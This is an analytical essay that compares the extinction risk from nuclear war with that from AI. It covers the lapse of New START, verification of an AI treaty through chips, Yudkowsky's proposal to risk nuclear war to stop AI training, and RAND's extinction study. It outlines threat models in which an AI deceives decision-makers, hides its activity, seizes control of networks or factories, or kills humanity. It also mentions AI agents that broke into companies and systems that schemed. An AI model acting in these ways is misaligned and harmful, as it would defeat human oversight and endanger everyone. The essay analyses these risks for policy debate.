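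New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, was the last treaty to limit American and Russian arsenals. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. The combined limit for both countries was 3,100 warheads, about a quarter of today's world total. The treaty did not cover stored warheads or short-range weapons.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not let Americans inspect nuclear sites while NATO sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia also stopped the required exchanges of data, though both governments said they were still observing the treaty's limits.

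Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but President Trump did not take up the offer. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that he called the treaty a "bad deal" that Russia was violating and wanted a better one. His officials objected that New START ignored Russia's short-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. Russia replied that a wider treaty should then cover Britain and France as well. China refuses to join while its arsenal is so much smaller than the other two. SIPRI's figures support its point about size, since even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of either the Russian or the American stockpile today.

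The day after New START expired, the Kremlin said that both countries saw a need to start talks as soon as possible (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Six months later, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time in any case (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

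On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and did not mention treaty negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used the same words in 1985, two years before the INF Treaty, so such a declaration can come before real cuts. However, Putin acknowledged that this one set no ambitious goals.

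The United States and Russia can now put more of their stored warheads on missiles and bombers. Kristensen and colleagues count about 3,470 deployed long-range warheads between the two countries. Russia has some 810 more in storage and the United States at most 1,930, so the total could reach about 6,200 without either country building anything. That would make a sudden war deadlier. A long arms race could matter more for extinction risk because, as Shulman points out, the great powers could build far larger arsenals than they have ever had.

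The political half of Coxon's claim is therefore true only of what governments are able to do. They know how to limit one another's missiles and verify compliance because they have done both, but Russia and the United States now have no agreement to do either.

### What inspectors can count

Verification, or checking that the other parties to a treaty are complying, works fairly well for nuclear weapons because of how countries have to make them. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large plants that are hard to hide. Both materials are radioactive, so inspectors can measure them and keep accounts. Seismic instruments can record a test explosion from thousands of kilometres away. Missile silos, submarine bases and bomber airfields show up in satellite photographs, and inspectors can visit them to check the declared numbers.

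Finished warheads are hard to track because one would fit in a garage, so the treaties mostly counted the missiles and bombers that carry warheads and left out those in storage. Even easier checks, such as those for nuclear tests, leave room for dispute. In February 2026 an American diplomat accused China of secretly testing nuclear weapons.

AI differs on nearly every one of these points, though not always for the worse.

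| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredient | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Traces | Radiation, large plants | Sales records, large data centres |
| Signs of a test | Shock waves, sometimes fallout | High power use, as in ordinary services |
| Making another one | New material for every warhead | Copying a file, plus chips to run it |
| Builders | Governments from the start | Mostly private companies |
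| Civilian uses | Electricity, medicine, research | Almost any work with information |

### Chips, weights and data centres

The best hope for an AI treaty is to control chips, the scarce ingredient in AI. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz reviews, argue that chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain, so governments could control them in a way they cannot control data or algorithms. A country cut off from new chips would also fall behind as its old ones wore out and went out of date, whereas plutonium lasts for thousands of years. Baker, who has studied the successes and failures of nuclear verification, thinks verifying an AI treaty could become no harder than what inspectors have handled before, if the treaty concentrates on hardware and somebody develops the methods in advance.

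Sastry and colleagues also note that the comparison with uranium is imperfect because chips give off no radiation, which makes hidden ones harder to find. American officials are already looking into the alleged smuggling of top-end AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

The weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, are the more serious problem because a thief can copy them without limit, unlike a stolen warhead, and the original owner still has them too. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) draws the same contrast for weights that a company publishes, noting that fission needs rare materials and complex plants while a released model spreads cheaply.

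Copies of a stolen model still need chips to run on. If each copy needed, say, eight chips, 100,000 copies would need 800,000, which only a large data centre could supply. Hardware controls would therefore still limit what most thieves could do. They would do little to stop someone from running a few copies in a small building, and even a few might be dangerous if they were superintelligent.

Hardware limits also become less effective over time. The laws of physics fix how much plutonium a given bomb design needs, but researchers keep finding ways to train the same model with less computing. Suppose a treaty bans training runs on more than 100,000 chips, and the number needed for a given ability halves every year (another invented figure). After three years, 12,500 chips would be enough, and the banned system would be legal to build. A treaty would have to keep lowering its limits, which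 will be hard if governments negotiate at the pace Peskov expects for a successor to New START. Makrehchi doubts that treaties can be fast enough and thinks AI rules must work at "software speed".

Civilian use also makes AI agreements harder to verify. Power station fuel has a much lower concentration of uranium-235 than bomb material, and inspectors can measure the difference. But an operator might use the same data centre to answer customers' questions one week and train a forbidden model the next. Hickey, another scholar in Hatz's review, concludes from the INF Treaty that future agreements need ways to tell permitted systems from restricted ones. Engineers could build some of these into the hardware, but they would have to start well before a treaty depends on them.

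Private developers make control harder in some ways and easier in others. They have commercial reasons to hurry, and a treaty between governments binds them only through national laws. But governments can pass such laws, and the works Hatz reviews on domestic safety regulation are fairly optimistic because nuclear power and aviation offer tested models. Company employees can also speak more freely than Manhattan Project scientists could. In July 2026, more than 1,000 people in the industry, including Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown.

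A treaty on superintelligence would have one clear political advantage over nuclear disarmament. Nobody has a superintelligence yet, so no government would have to give one up or trust that a rival had destroyed its own. The drawback is that nobody has seen one do harm. Several scholars in the review point out that Hiroshima gave governments a shared understanding of the danger of nuclear weapons, and that governments have no such understanding about AI.

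### Treaties modelled on an unlike weapon

Critics can reasonably ask how advocates who insist that AI is nothing like the bomb can propose an international agency or treaty modelled on those for nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares list ten differences between the two in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and admit on the same page that the analogies "only apply in narrow ways".

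One reply answers the charge of contradiction by separating superintelligence from the things a treaty would control. Superintelligence would be dangerous because it could plan, adapt and resist. A treaty would have to work before anyone built it, and its inspectors would be checking chips and buildings, which, like uranium plants, can't resist. But some of the ten differences that advocates cite to show that AI is worse than the bomb would also make a treaty harder to reach and to check. These include easy copying, the venture-backed companies and the experts' disagreement about whether there is any danger.

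Hatz defends the nuclear comparison more generally. She finds that scholars use it for several purposes that do not require the two technologies to be alike. They borrow concepts from it, such as the deterrence theory behind mutual assured AI malfunction, and learn what not to do. They also use it to make bold proposals respectable, because serious people once proposed to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. Scholars can also learn from the differences between the technologies. Many of the works she reviews discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear materials, and most of those conclude that a straight copy would not work.

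Ord studied the Manhattan Project's security and found that Soviet spies defeated it. He infers that an AI company with equally good security would still leak its main ideas and have rivals close behind, so it should not put off safety research until just before it builds something dangerous. Ding found that when the United States tried to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, the more complex devices required close cooperation and much trust, because each side risked exposing its secrets. He concludes that sharing AI safety methods, including an AI equivalent of coded locks, would require the same.

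Hatz's review gives good evidence of how people use the nuclear analogy, but weaker evidence that they are right to use it. She searched for works that explicitly use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and excluded those that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough detail. A scholar who thought the comparison useless would be unlikely to write a work that met these criteria. One can also learn from the Baruch Plan without thinking that a new one would succeed. That requires the two cases to be alike in the ways that matter, above all in whether each side can check on the other.

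### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, though not about limiting it. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). At a summit in Washington that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue in November. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, said the channel could be used if AI agents broke into American or Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies. Neither government, he said, has a clear way to assure the other that it did not order such an attack. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked what would count as an incident and who would answer the call.

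Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent also said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. This could lead Beijing to see American proposals for hardware controls much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan. Trump said that he and Xi thought guardrails were good, but he rejected global regulation of AI on the same day, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

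Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Nuclear arms control also began with modest steps, which is consistent with his view. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban crisis, and took another nine years to sign the first limits on their arsenals. AI has changed a great deal in the same length of time, as OpenAI had not yet released its first GPT model nine years before the Shenzhen meeting.

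## Yudkowsky's proposal to accept nuclear risk to stop AI training

Suppose the United States and China signed a treaty against superintelligence, and a third country refused to join and kept building one. Yudkowsky thinks the signatories should be willing to bomb that country's data centre, even if it has nuclear weapons and might use them in response. His proposal depends heavily on the view that AI is a greater danger than nuclear war.

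### The article in TIME

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky (2023) wrote in his TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improved.

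Yudkowsky wrote in the article that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations than of the moratorium being violated" and willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wrote that they should also explicitly make preventing extinction from AI a "priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

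Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". Futurism described his solution as shutting AI down "by any means necessary". Vice's headline is closer to Yudkowsky's article than its summary is, because someone who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, and expects some people to survive a nuclear war, would prefer the war. But the article contains no nuclear threat. It describes an airstrike on a data centre, and the nuclear risk comes from how the owner might respond.

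Yudkowsky soon made the same distinction, explaining that he meant an exchange started by the other country and that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He argued that if Britain, the United States and China believed a large GPU cluster might kill everyone, they would destroy one in Russia despite the threat of retaliation, and that it would be safer if Russia knew this beforehand. He granted that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that an alliance ready to strike an outsider would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as the nearest precedent. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

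### From an article to a draft treaty

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page of their book's 2025 online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a government that understood the danger would have no reason to break a ban, because superintelligence would kill its own leaders too. Against a government that did not understand the danger, they would accept limited military action, "or even war, if a non-compliant nation chooses to escalate". They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

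Their *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would let a signatory take "Protective Actions" against any country, whether or not it had joined the treaty, on credible evidence that the country was trying to build superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military attacks on AI hardware. Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council would come first, except in emergencies. The attacker would have to name its targets and say what would make it stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. A council of 15 countries would review each attack afterwards.

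Signatories would also promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or retaliate for it. That promise would not bind countries that have not signed, which are the most likely targets. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a company that only wanted a better translation program could become a target. An attack on it would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

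A footnote to the draft calls the creation of one superintelligence by an outsider "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange". This claim is weaker than the book's thesis, since such an exchange would probably leave survivors. If the two dangers were comparable, it would make little sense to run a large risk of nuclear war to prevent a small risk of superintelligence.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out another version, drafted for MIRI and built around the United States and China. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. About 30 models had already passed ten times that level by 2025. The agreement would also require supervision of any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost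 roughly $500,000. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so even at full speed they would need about two years to reach the banned level.

The MIRI version also permits narrow military operations when other methods have failed. Its governing council would at first consist of the United States and China and would decide unanimously. The council therefore seems unable to find that either country bombed a target without good cause unless that country agrees.

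### North Korea, and the war with Iran

In April 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Yudkowsky restated the proposal in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). This time his example was North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, he argues, diplomats should tell it to shut the site down or have it destroyed with conventional weapons. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but does not think the risk would justify leaving the data centre alone. He denies ever proposing to "nuke" data centres, and calls the taboo against first use of nuclear weapons "one of the great triumphs of the post-WW2 era".

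The wording of the TIME article covers both North Korea and Russia, but North Korea is a much easier case for the proposal because Russia has about a hundred times as many warheads.

The Iranian precedent has also become less reassuring. Suiche, in *Odd Lots*, describes a far larger war that began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli forces launched nearly 900 strikes in 12 hours. Iran fired back 247 ballistic missiles and 230 drones. The limited strike of 2025 may not have caused that war, but it clearly did not end the conflict. Iranian drones also hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, according to Forever Wars' *When The War Goes AI, The Data Centers Will Be Targets*. This sets a precedent for military attacks on data centres, though neither country could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

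### Working the trade-off

Suppose a policy lowers the chance of human extinction from AI by *d* and adds a chance *q* of a nuclear war that kills 5 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, roughly the number who would go without food in the worst case of the famine study by Xia's team. Counting only people now alive, the policy saves more lives than it costs when:

*d × 8.2 billion > q × 5 billion, or d > 0.61q*

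Someone who gives most weight to humanity's future, as Parfit did, would compare the two chances of extinction instead. If the war had a 2% chance of killing everyone, the policy would pay when:

*d > 0.02q*

The first threshold is about thirty times the second. The war kills 61% of people, so it is 61% as bad as extinction when measured in present lives. It is only 2% as bad when measured by the loss of the future, because the chance that nobody survives is 2%. If the policy raised the chance of war by 5 percentage points, it would have to cut the AI risk by about 3 points to break even on the first measure, but by only 0.1 points on the second.

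These inputs are illustrative. The 2% is close to what the superforecasters' medians imply for a nuclear catastrophe, but the gap would widen to about 600-fold if the chance of such a catastrophe causing extinction were 1 in 1,000, and narrow to six-fold if it were 10%. The threshold for present lives also depends on the number of deaths, and would fall from 0.61*q* to about 0.012*q* if North Korean retaliation killed 100 million people (an invented figure).

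The table shows how much added risk of the larger war each estimate of AI risk would justify if the policy halved that AI risk. It treats Ord's figure as a chance of extinction, although his definition also includes other outcomes.

| Chance that AI causes extinction | *d* (percentage points) | Highest *q*, counting people now alive | Highest *q*, counting humanity's future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (someone nearly certain) | 47.5 | 78% | Any |
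| 10% (Ord) | 5 | 8.2% | Any |
| 3% (AI experts, 2022) | 1.5 | 2.5% | 75% |
| 0.38% (superforecasters, 2022) | 0.19 | 0.3% | 9.5% |

Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky does not need Parfit's argument, because accepting a very large risk of nuclear war to stop AI would save lives in expectation even if only people alive today counted. How much weight to give future lives matters much more for people with middling or low estimates of AI risk. A superforecaster who gave most of the weight to future lives would accept almost a one in ten chance of killing 5 billion people to remove an AI risk of about 1 in 500.

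Anyone who finds that absurd can question the measure, but the inputs may also be wrong. They leave out Shulman's point that a war could ruin the future without killing everyone. If the war had a further 10% chance of causing such a permanent loss, the threshold would rise to 0.12*q*, and the superforecaster's limit would fall from 9.5% to 1.6%. The calculation also leaves out any benefits of the banned AI, such as curing diseases.

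### When one estimate decides everything

Critics can accept the proposal's arithmetic but reject its value for *d*. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book found its central thesis unproven. Vice objected that Yudkowsky was asking leaders to fear a hypothetical machine more than weapons whose effects everyone has seen.

One answer is that the treaty would exist only if several great powers shared the fear, which makes it less likely that one person's mistaken estimate would start a war. But governments can make the same mistake, and they might join for other reasons, such as keeping their lead in AI. A better answer is that *d* does not have to be near certainty to justify some nuclear risk. That is true on either measure, but it supports a risk proportionate to the evidence, and the TIME article set no upper limit on that risk.

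### A threat that provokes

Critics also ask readers to imagine China announcing that AI endangered everyone and giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI or have its data centres bombed. Washington would almost certainly refuse, partly because giving in would invite another ultimatum. It might also hide its data centres and speed up its research. China would then have to back down or start a war, and the threat would have raised *q* while *d* stayed at zero or turned negative.

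Yudkowsky replies that wars often start because one side misjudges what the other will fight over. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he cites the view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook Britain's polite warnings for weakness. He also imagines a coalition of great powers, which would be much harder to defy than a single rival.

Plain warnings reduce misunderstanding, but they can't remove a real disagreement. A government that thought superintelligence was safe and valuable might understand the threat and still refuse to comply. Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a larger war, but neither country had nuclear weapons. The signatories could also be wrong about what was in the building, as the United States was about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

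A coalition this determined could also take many other measures, such as cutting off an outsider's chips, trade and internet access, and spending enormous sums on safety research. The threat to a nuclear-armed country should therefore be credited only with the reduction in risk it adds to those measures. Suppose a treaty without the threat would lower the risk of AI extinction from 10% to 4%, and adding the threat would lower it to 3.5% but create a 2% chance of the larger war. The whole package passes both tests, because *d* is 6.5 points and *q* is 2. But the threat itself accounts for only half a point of *d* and all of *q*, so it fails the test for present lives, though it still passes the test for humanity's future.

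Yudkowsky thinks a single country outside the treaty could undo it. If he is right about superintelligence, the last country's compliance matters as much as that of all the others together. But there is much less reason to threaten force if trade and chip controls could hold that country back for decades.

Supporters can also point out that governments already accept some nuclear risk for smaller stakes. The United States has promised to defend its NATO allies, which means risking a nuclear war with Russia over the borders of a small country. Deterrence relies on a threat that might have to be carried out. This is a good reply to the claim that no goal could justify adding to the risk of nuclear war, but it does not show that Yudkowsky's threat is as safe as NATO's. A rival can avoid war with NATO by not attacking its members, whereas Yudkowsky's coalition would attack a country for continuing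 AI training that it had never agreed to stop.

### People who never agreed

Many of the war's victims would live in countries that had no say in the threat and nothing to do with AI. This is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, who object to superintelligence partly because nobody has consented to the risk.

They reply that AI companies already risk everyone's lives, so doing nothing would not respect consent either. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that a product that can kill people on the other side of the planet is a matter for international negotiation. That is a fair answer if AI is as dangerous as he thinks, but it supports a treaty that many countries help to write more than one that two countries control. For example, a poor country that wanted to train a medical AI would have to join the treaty or give up access to large numbers of chips. The drafts permit narrow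 medical systems, so the country might not have to give up the project if it joined.

### Where the reasoning stops

Even if *q* is 100%, the policy meets the second threshold whenever *d* is above 2 percentage points. Someone who relied on that formula alone would approve of starting a war that killed 5 billion people to remove a 3% risk from AI. The same reasoning could lead individuals to violence. After the attack on Altman's house, the engineer John Alioto debated the host, Shapira, in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* Alioto argued that the airstrike passage was violent rhetoric that had helped create the moment. Shapira completely disagreed.

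Yudkowsky answers that he is calling for law, which people can predict and avoid. He adds that private violence would not work. If an attack closed one AI company, the others would buy its chips and carry on, whereas a ban has to work everywhere. He says desperation would not make violence work, just as killing puppies would not cure a child's cancer.

This is a convincing case against attacking AI companies and their staff. But it depends partly on the claim that such attacks are useless, so it does not firmly rule out force by governments, which might work. Yudkowsky's rejection of nuclear strikes has a similar weakness. He values the nuclear taboo for its own sake, but he also says breaking it is unnecessary because a conventional missile would be enough. If a data centre deep under a mountain could survive every conventional missile, the formula would favour a nuclear one. To rule that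 out, he would need to treat the taboo as binding even when breaking it seemed likely to save more lives.

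## The RAND extinction study and the charge of inconsistency

Advocates discount extinction by nuclear war partly because no published simulation of the climate or the food supply ends with everyone dead. They cannot point to such a simulation for AI either, yet many of them think AI could well kill everyone. Critics can fairly ask why the lack of a simulation is a reason to doubt extinction by nuclear war but not by AI.

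Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, comes close to making this charge in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, where he calls pandemics and nuclear war "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom". RAND is an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. In the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, says that the doomsday arguments "just don't really hold water". Neither man accuses anyone of a double standard, but the charge follows from comparing their doubts with the way advocates treat nuclear war. Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, concedes part of the charge in the Los Angeles Times article, admitting that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

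Not all scholars of war side with the critics. In *How AI Could Kill Us All*, Klare (2026) takes extinction seriously and argues that a superintelligent AI would owe "zero loyalty" to the people who made it. His main evidence is the Hugging Face incident, which is relevant to what an AI might pursue but not to how it could kill everyone.

Advocates also tend to judge nuclear weapons by today's arsenals and AI by systems that nobody has built. In the discussion of *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, its author accepted that more weapons, or different ones, could make extinction significantly more likely, and promised to clarify that the post was about present risks. AI would rank lower if both dangers were judged by what exists now. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could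 kill us all* (2026). If both were judged by what the century might bring, the nuclear estimate would have to include the enormous arsenals that Shulman thinks the great powers could build.

Familiarity may explain some of the difference. "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones," James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity*. His example is that people fear flying more than driving, although accident statistics show that driving is more dangerous. Nobody has such statistics for superintelligence, so a bias against new risks could explain why people fear AI without showing that they fear it too much.

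### What RAND tested

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Vermeer and two co-authors, an engineer and a mathematician. They began as sceptics about AI risk. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

The team ignored disasters that would leave survivors. It asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, and set aside whether one would try. This is close to asking for the conditional extinction probability, but the team wanted a yes-or-no answer. Its members doubted that numerical forecasts were much use to policymakers, so they did not estimate how likely any scenario was.

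They then worked through three threats that an AI might exploit: nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the planet.

The RAND researchers considered three ways an AI might bring about a nuclear attack, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length. A government might build AI into its launch decisions. An AI might deceive decision-makers with propaganda about an enemy or falsified technical data. Or it might take control without permission through computer networks, if safeguards weakened. The researchers found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

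Vermeer thinks this would most likely hold even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. He argues that there are too few to hit everyone or to irradiate all the farmland, and that even fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. The meteor comparison is the weakest of these arguments, because a war could produce far less ash and still starve billions. Some researchers still count nuclear war as a threat to the species. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports that a *Lancet* study lists it alongside the malicious use of AI, though it describes both as unlikely.

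The team could not rule out disease as a cause of extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, as in the worst of Rodriguez's three cases. Something would then have to kill more than 99% of those survivors to bring the population below 5,000. The researchers thought that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with a lethality of nearly 100%, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them after the people who ran its power stations and data centres had died.

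Only the heating scenario looked clearly fatal. People could survive ordinary climate change by moving, as far as the poles if necessary, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere habitable. If a gas had 20,000 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide per tonne, 300 megatons would cause as much warming as 6 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 150 years of emissions at 40 billion tonnes a year.

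The team called this "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of its hypothesis, but found AI's role unclear. A secret programme making 10 million tonnes a year would need 30 years to produce 300 million tonnes, and would have to hide its factories throughout.

The study therefore weakens the charge of inconsistency. Three sceptics asked whether each threat could kill everyone, and they roughly agreed with the advocates that nuclear war probably could not, while an AI might have other means that could. But the study only outlines how an AI might do this, which is much weaker support than the crop studies offer for nuclear winter. The team also tested the threats unevenly, counting only warheads that exist but allowing for gases that somebody would still have to make. And people could use the same gases and pathogens without an AI, as Vermeer himself accepts when he concludes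 that "we humans don't need AI's help to destroy ourselves".

### What an AI would need

The team identified four capabilities and concluded that an AI without all of them would fail:

- It has extinction as an objective.
- It controls the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants.
- It can persuade people to help and hide what it is doing.
- It can keep running without people to maintain it.

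Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. He notes that developers are trying to make AI more autonomous and have already seen systems capable of scheming and deception. The capabilities would probably occur together more often than if they were independent, since an AI that is good at deceiving people could more easily gain control of their factories.

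The objective is the most doubtful item. The researchers say that extinction would be implausible in their three scenarios "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". That makes sense for a hidden gas programme, which would have to be deliberate. But Soares expects people to die as a side effect of an AI's other projects. An AI that covered the planet with industry could make the climate unliveable without aiming to kill anyone, and none of the three scenarios covers this.

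In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a research group in Amsterdam, raises the related objection that killing everyone is easy for whoever already controls the world. An AI in that position could order some people to kill others, or have a small group make weapons for an invented reason. It also wouldn't need to hurry, because it might stay in control for billions of years.

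This is a good objection to the fourth requirement. In RAND's pandemic scenario, the AI loses its human workers while it still needs them, whereas an AI that ruled the world could keep them until it had built machines to replace them. But the objection applies only if the AI has already taken over, which is the hardest part. The question then becomes how an AI could win control of everyone rather than how it could kill them, and RAND did not set out to answer that.

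### An AI that has only warheads

RAND's nuclear finding is awkward for advocates because it also limits the extinction risk from an AI that can kill people only by starting a nuclear war. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI starts an all-out nuclear war this century, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that such a war kills everyone. The extinction risk is then 1 in 10,000. Even if AI were certain to start the war, the risk would be 1 in 1,000, a hundredth of Ord's estimate for AI. The Los Angeles Times puts nuclear winter first in its list of AI doomsday scenarios, but anyone who expects people to survive a nuclear war cannot make it a large part of the case that AI threatens extinction.

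An AI could do somewhat more damage with the warheads than a government would, because a government would aim many of them at military targets and an AI could choose targets that would produce more smoke. RAND allowed for that. A greater danger is that an AI might combine methods. The researchers point out that a pathogen might not need to be more than 99% lethal if nuclear strikes then hit the remaining population centres. They were also more pessimistic than Rodriguez about a small surviving population, which they thought could face a high risk of extinction from the next natural disaster. In a combined attack, though, the added risk of extinction comes from the disease and the pursuit of survivors, so advocates still have to explain how an AI would manage both.

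### Sudden attack or slow damage

Some critics think the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading from the start. *Today's AI Threat: More like Nuclear Winter than Nuclear War*, an essay from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, objects to equating AI with the sudden, immediate effects of a nuclear attack. It traces that analogy to the early Cold War, before people understood the wider consequences of such an attack. It recommends thinking of AI as a disruption to global systems, with effects that cascade in complex and uncertain ways. Its examples are already visible: disinformation, political polarisation and synthetic media that make it harder to agree on what is real.

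RAND researcher Benjamin Boudreaux has a similar worry. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), he describes "a slow-moving catastrophe", like climate change, that weakens the institutions people need to live meaningful lives. Such a catastrophe would not require superintelligence. His colleague Jonathan Welburn fears a system in which a few owners hold all the wealth and make all the decisions, but he expects it to be temporary, even if it harms several generations.

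Advocates can answer that these are different dangers. Polarisation and inequality will not kill everyone, and Yudkowsky and Soares are not writing about the chatbots and feeds that produce them. The choice of analogy doesn't lower AI's ranking either, because nuclear winter, though slower than the explosions, would kill far more people.

The essay is stronger on policy. It warns that all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous dynamics of the nuclear arms race. A government that sees AI as a decisive weapon may conclude that it must develop it first. This is a reason to describe the danger carefully, but it isn't evidence of how large the danger is.

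### One war under two headings

Published work differs on whether a nuclear war that an AI system sets off counts as an AI risk or a nuclear risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* counts such wars as an AI risk, including cases where AI raises the stakes of a conflict between great powers and cases where automated systems miscalculate or undermine nuclear deterrence. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* instead treats AI as making known dangers more likely, which leaves the war as a nuclear risk.

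Whether nuclear wars started through AI count as nuclear risk or AI risk can reverse a close ranking. In an invented example, nuclear wars unrelated to AI carry a 0.08% risk of extinction, nuclear wars started through AI carry 0.04%, and all other AI disasters carry 0.1%. Nuclear weapons rank higher, at 0.12% to 0.1%, if the wars started through AI count as nuclear risk, but AI ranks higher, at 0.14% to 0.08%, if they count as AI risk.

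| Where the AI-started wars go | Nuclear risk | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Under nuclear weapons | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| Under AI | 0.08% | 0.14% |
| Under both | 0.12% | 0.14% |

The total risk is 0.22%, but anyone who added up the last row would get 0.26%.

The overlap matters less for the published estimates of extinction. In 2022, superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.38% from AI and 0.074% from nuclear weapons. If they had counted every nuclear war started by AI under AI, moving those wars to the nuclear total would make the two figures equal only if the wars carried an extinction risk of about 0.15%. If a nuclear catastrophe has a 1 in 54 chance of killing everyone, AI would need about an 8% chance of starting one to reach that risk. The superforecasters gave only a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe of any kind.

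The overlap matters much more for catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters gave a 4% chance of such a catastrophe from nuclear weapons. If they counted wars started by AI only under nuclear weapons, and those wars made up about a quarter of the 4%, counting them under AI instead would put AI first.

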